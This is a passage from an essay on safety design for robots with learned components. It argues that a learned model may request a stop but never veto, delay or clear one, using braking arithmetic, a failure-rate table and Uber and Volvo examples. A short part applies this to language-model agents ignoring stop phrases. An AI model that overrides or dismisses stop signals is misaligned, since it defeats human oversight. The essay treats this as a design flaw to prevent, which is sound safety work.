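Much of the useful communication can run one way, from the safety computer to the task computer. If the safety computer reports a person three metres away, the task computer can slow the arm early enough to avoid a stop. If the task computer ignores or misinterprets the report, the safety computer still stops the arm. The designer only has to ensure that the safety computer never waits for a reply.

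The safety computer should limit how it uses information from the task computer. If an arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second toward a hand 150 millimetres away, normal braking at 2 m/s² stops it in 63 millimetres. If the task computer wrongly reports that the arm is carrying hot oil, and the safety computer brakes at 0.5 m/s² to avoid a spill, the arm needs 250 millimetres to stop and hits the hand at about 0.3 metres per second. The safety computer should use the gentler braking only if its own sensors show enough room for it.

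Context from the task computer can then improve a stop when there is time, without making the stop too late when there isn't. Some stops will still be rough, and the arm may spill the oil to avoid hitting the hand. That priority seems right in most cases, although boiling oil near a face might be an exception that the designer has to decide on in advance.

### Requests without a veto

A simple rule would combine the advantages of both approaches. A learned component may request a stop, but it may not veto, delay or clear one. In software, the first part is a single line:

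```
stop = button or light_curtain or watchdog or learned_request
```

The difference between a request and a veto is larger than it may seem. Suppose that the light curtain misses one dangerous approach in 10,000, and a learned detector misses one in ten:

| Arrangement | Dangerous approaches missed |
|---|---|
| Light curtain alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| The detector can also request a stop, and the two fail independently | 1 in 100,000 |
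| The same, but half of the light curtain's misses have a cause that also disables the detector | About 1 in 18,000 |
| The detector can cancel the light curtain's stops | About 1 in 10 |

A mediocre detector makes the system ten times better if it can only add stops, and a thousand times worse if it can cancel them. The third row shows that even when the rule holds, shared causes of failure remove most of the improvement. They can't make the system worse than the light curtain alone, provided that adding the detector doesn't interfere with the light curtain.

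The rule would have prohibited Uber's one-second delay before braking, and any design that let the driving software override Volvo's emergency brake to follow its own planned path. In a software agent, the rule allows the language model to stop when a user writes "please leave my emails alone", but not to dismiss a message that matches the list of stop phrases as not meant seriously.

#### Keep-away distances

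The age-dependent distance breaks the rule because it lets the classifier in effect veto a stop. Without the classifier, the arm would stop 300 millimetres from any object. When the classifier reports a carton, the arm continues to within 164 millimetres. If the classifier mistook a gloved hand for a carton, the arm would pass much too close to the hand.

To obey the rule, the designer would have to enforce a fixed distance with conventional sensors and let the classifier only increase it. But then the arm would stop for cartons again, losing the main advantage of understanding the scene. As a compromise, the arm could pass closer only at a speed too low to injure a person it touched, with the speed limit enforced outside the learned software. A wrong classification would then lead to a light touch, and the arm would slow down at each carton but not get stuck. This works for a smooth gripper,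 but not for one holding a knife.

#### Stops that need skill

A strict ban on delays doesn't suit a humanoid that has to sit down before its power goes off, or an arm that needs its VLA to set down a pan. For these machines, the rule should let a learned component influence how the machine stops, within a time limit that the component can't extend, like the humanoid's power timer. If the arm has two seconds to set down the pan, its motors lose their torque then, whether or not the pan is down.

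The designer then has to keep people out of the area that the arm could reach or spill something into within two seconds. For a fast arm, that area may be so large that a rougher but immediate stop is safer.

#### Needless requests

The rule treats an extra stop as harmless. This is nearly true for the packing arm, because a hold delays it by a few seconds. But a humanoid on stairs may fall each time it stops needlessly, and a car that brakes hard without reason may be hit from behind. A stop request from a learned model should therefore trigger the gentlest response that deals with the suspected danger, such as slowing down or holding with the power on. Only the button, a conventional safety function or an expired timer should cut the power.

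People will also want to turn off a detector that raises too many alarms, as the probe on OpenVLA would. They should be able to do so without disabling anything else. If the detector has its own input to the safety relay and its own switch, turning it off leaves the machine as safe as it was before the detector was installed. That is no longer true if the designer has since raised the arm's speed or removed a light curtain because the detector seemed reliable.

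#### Clearing a stop

Letting a detector withdraw its own stop request can be dangerous, even though the arm would have kept moving without the detector. A worker who sees the arm standing still may reach in to straighten a carton. If the detector then clears its alarm as false, the arm starts moving with the worker's hand in its way.

A learned component should be able to report that it no longer detects a problem, but something else should permit the restart. If nobody can get near a robot arm, a short delay and an unobstructed light curtain may be enough. If someone can, a person should check that the area is empty and then press the reset button before the arm restarts.
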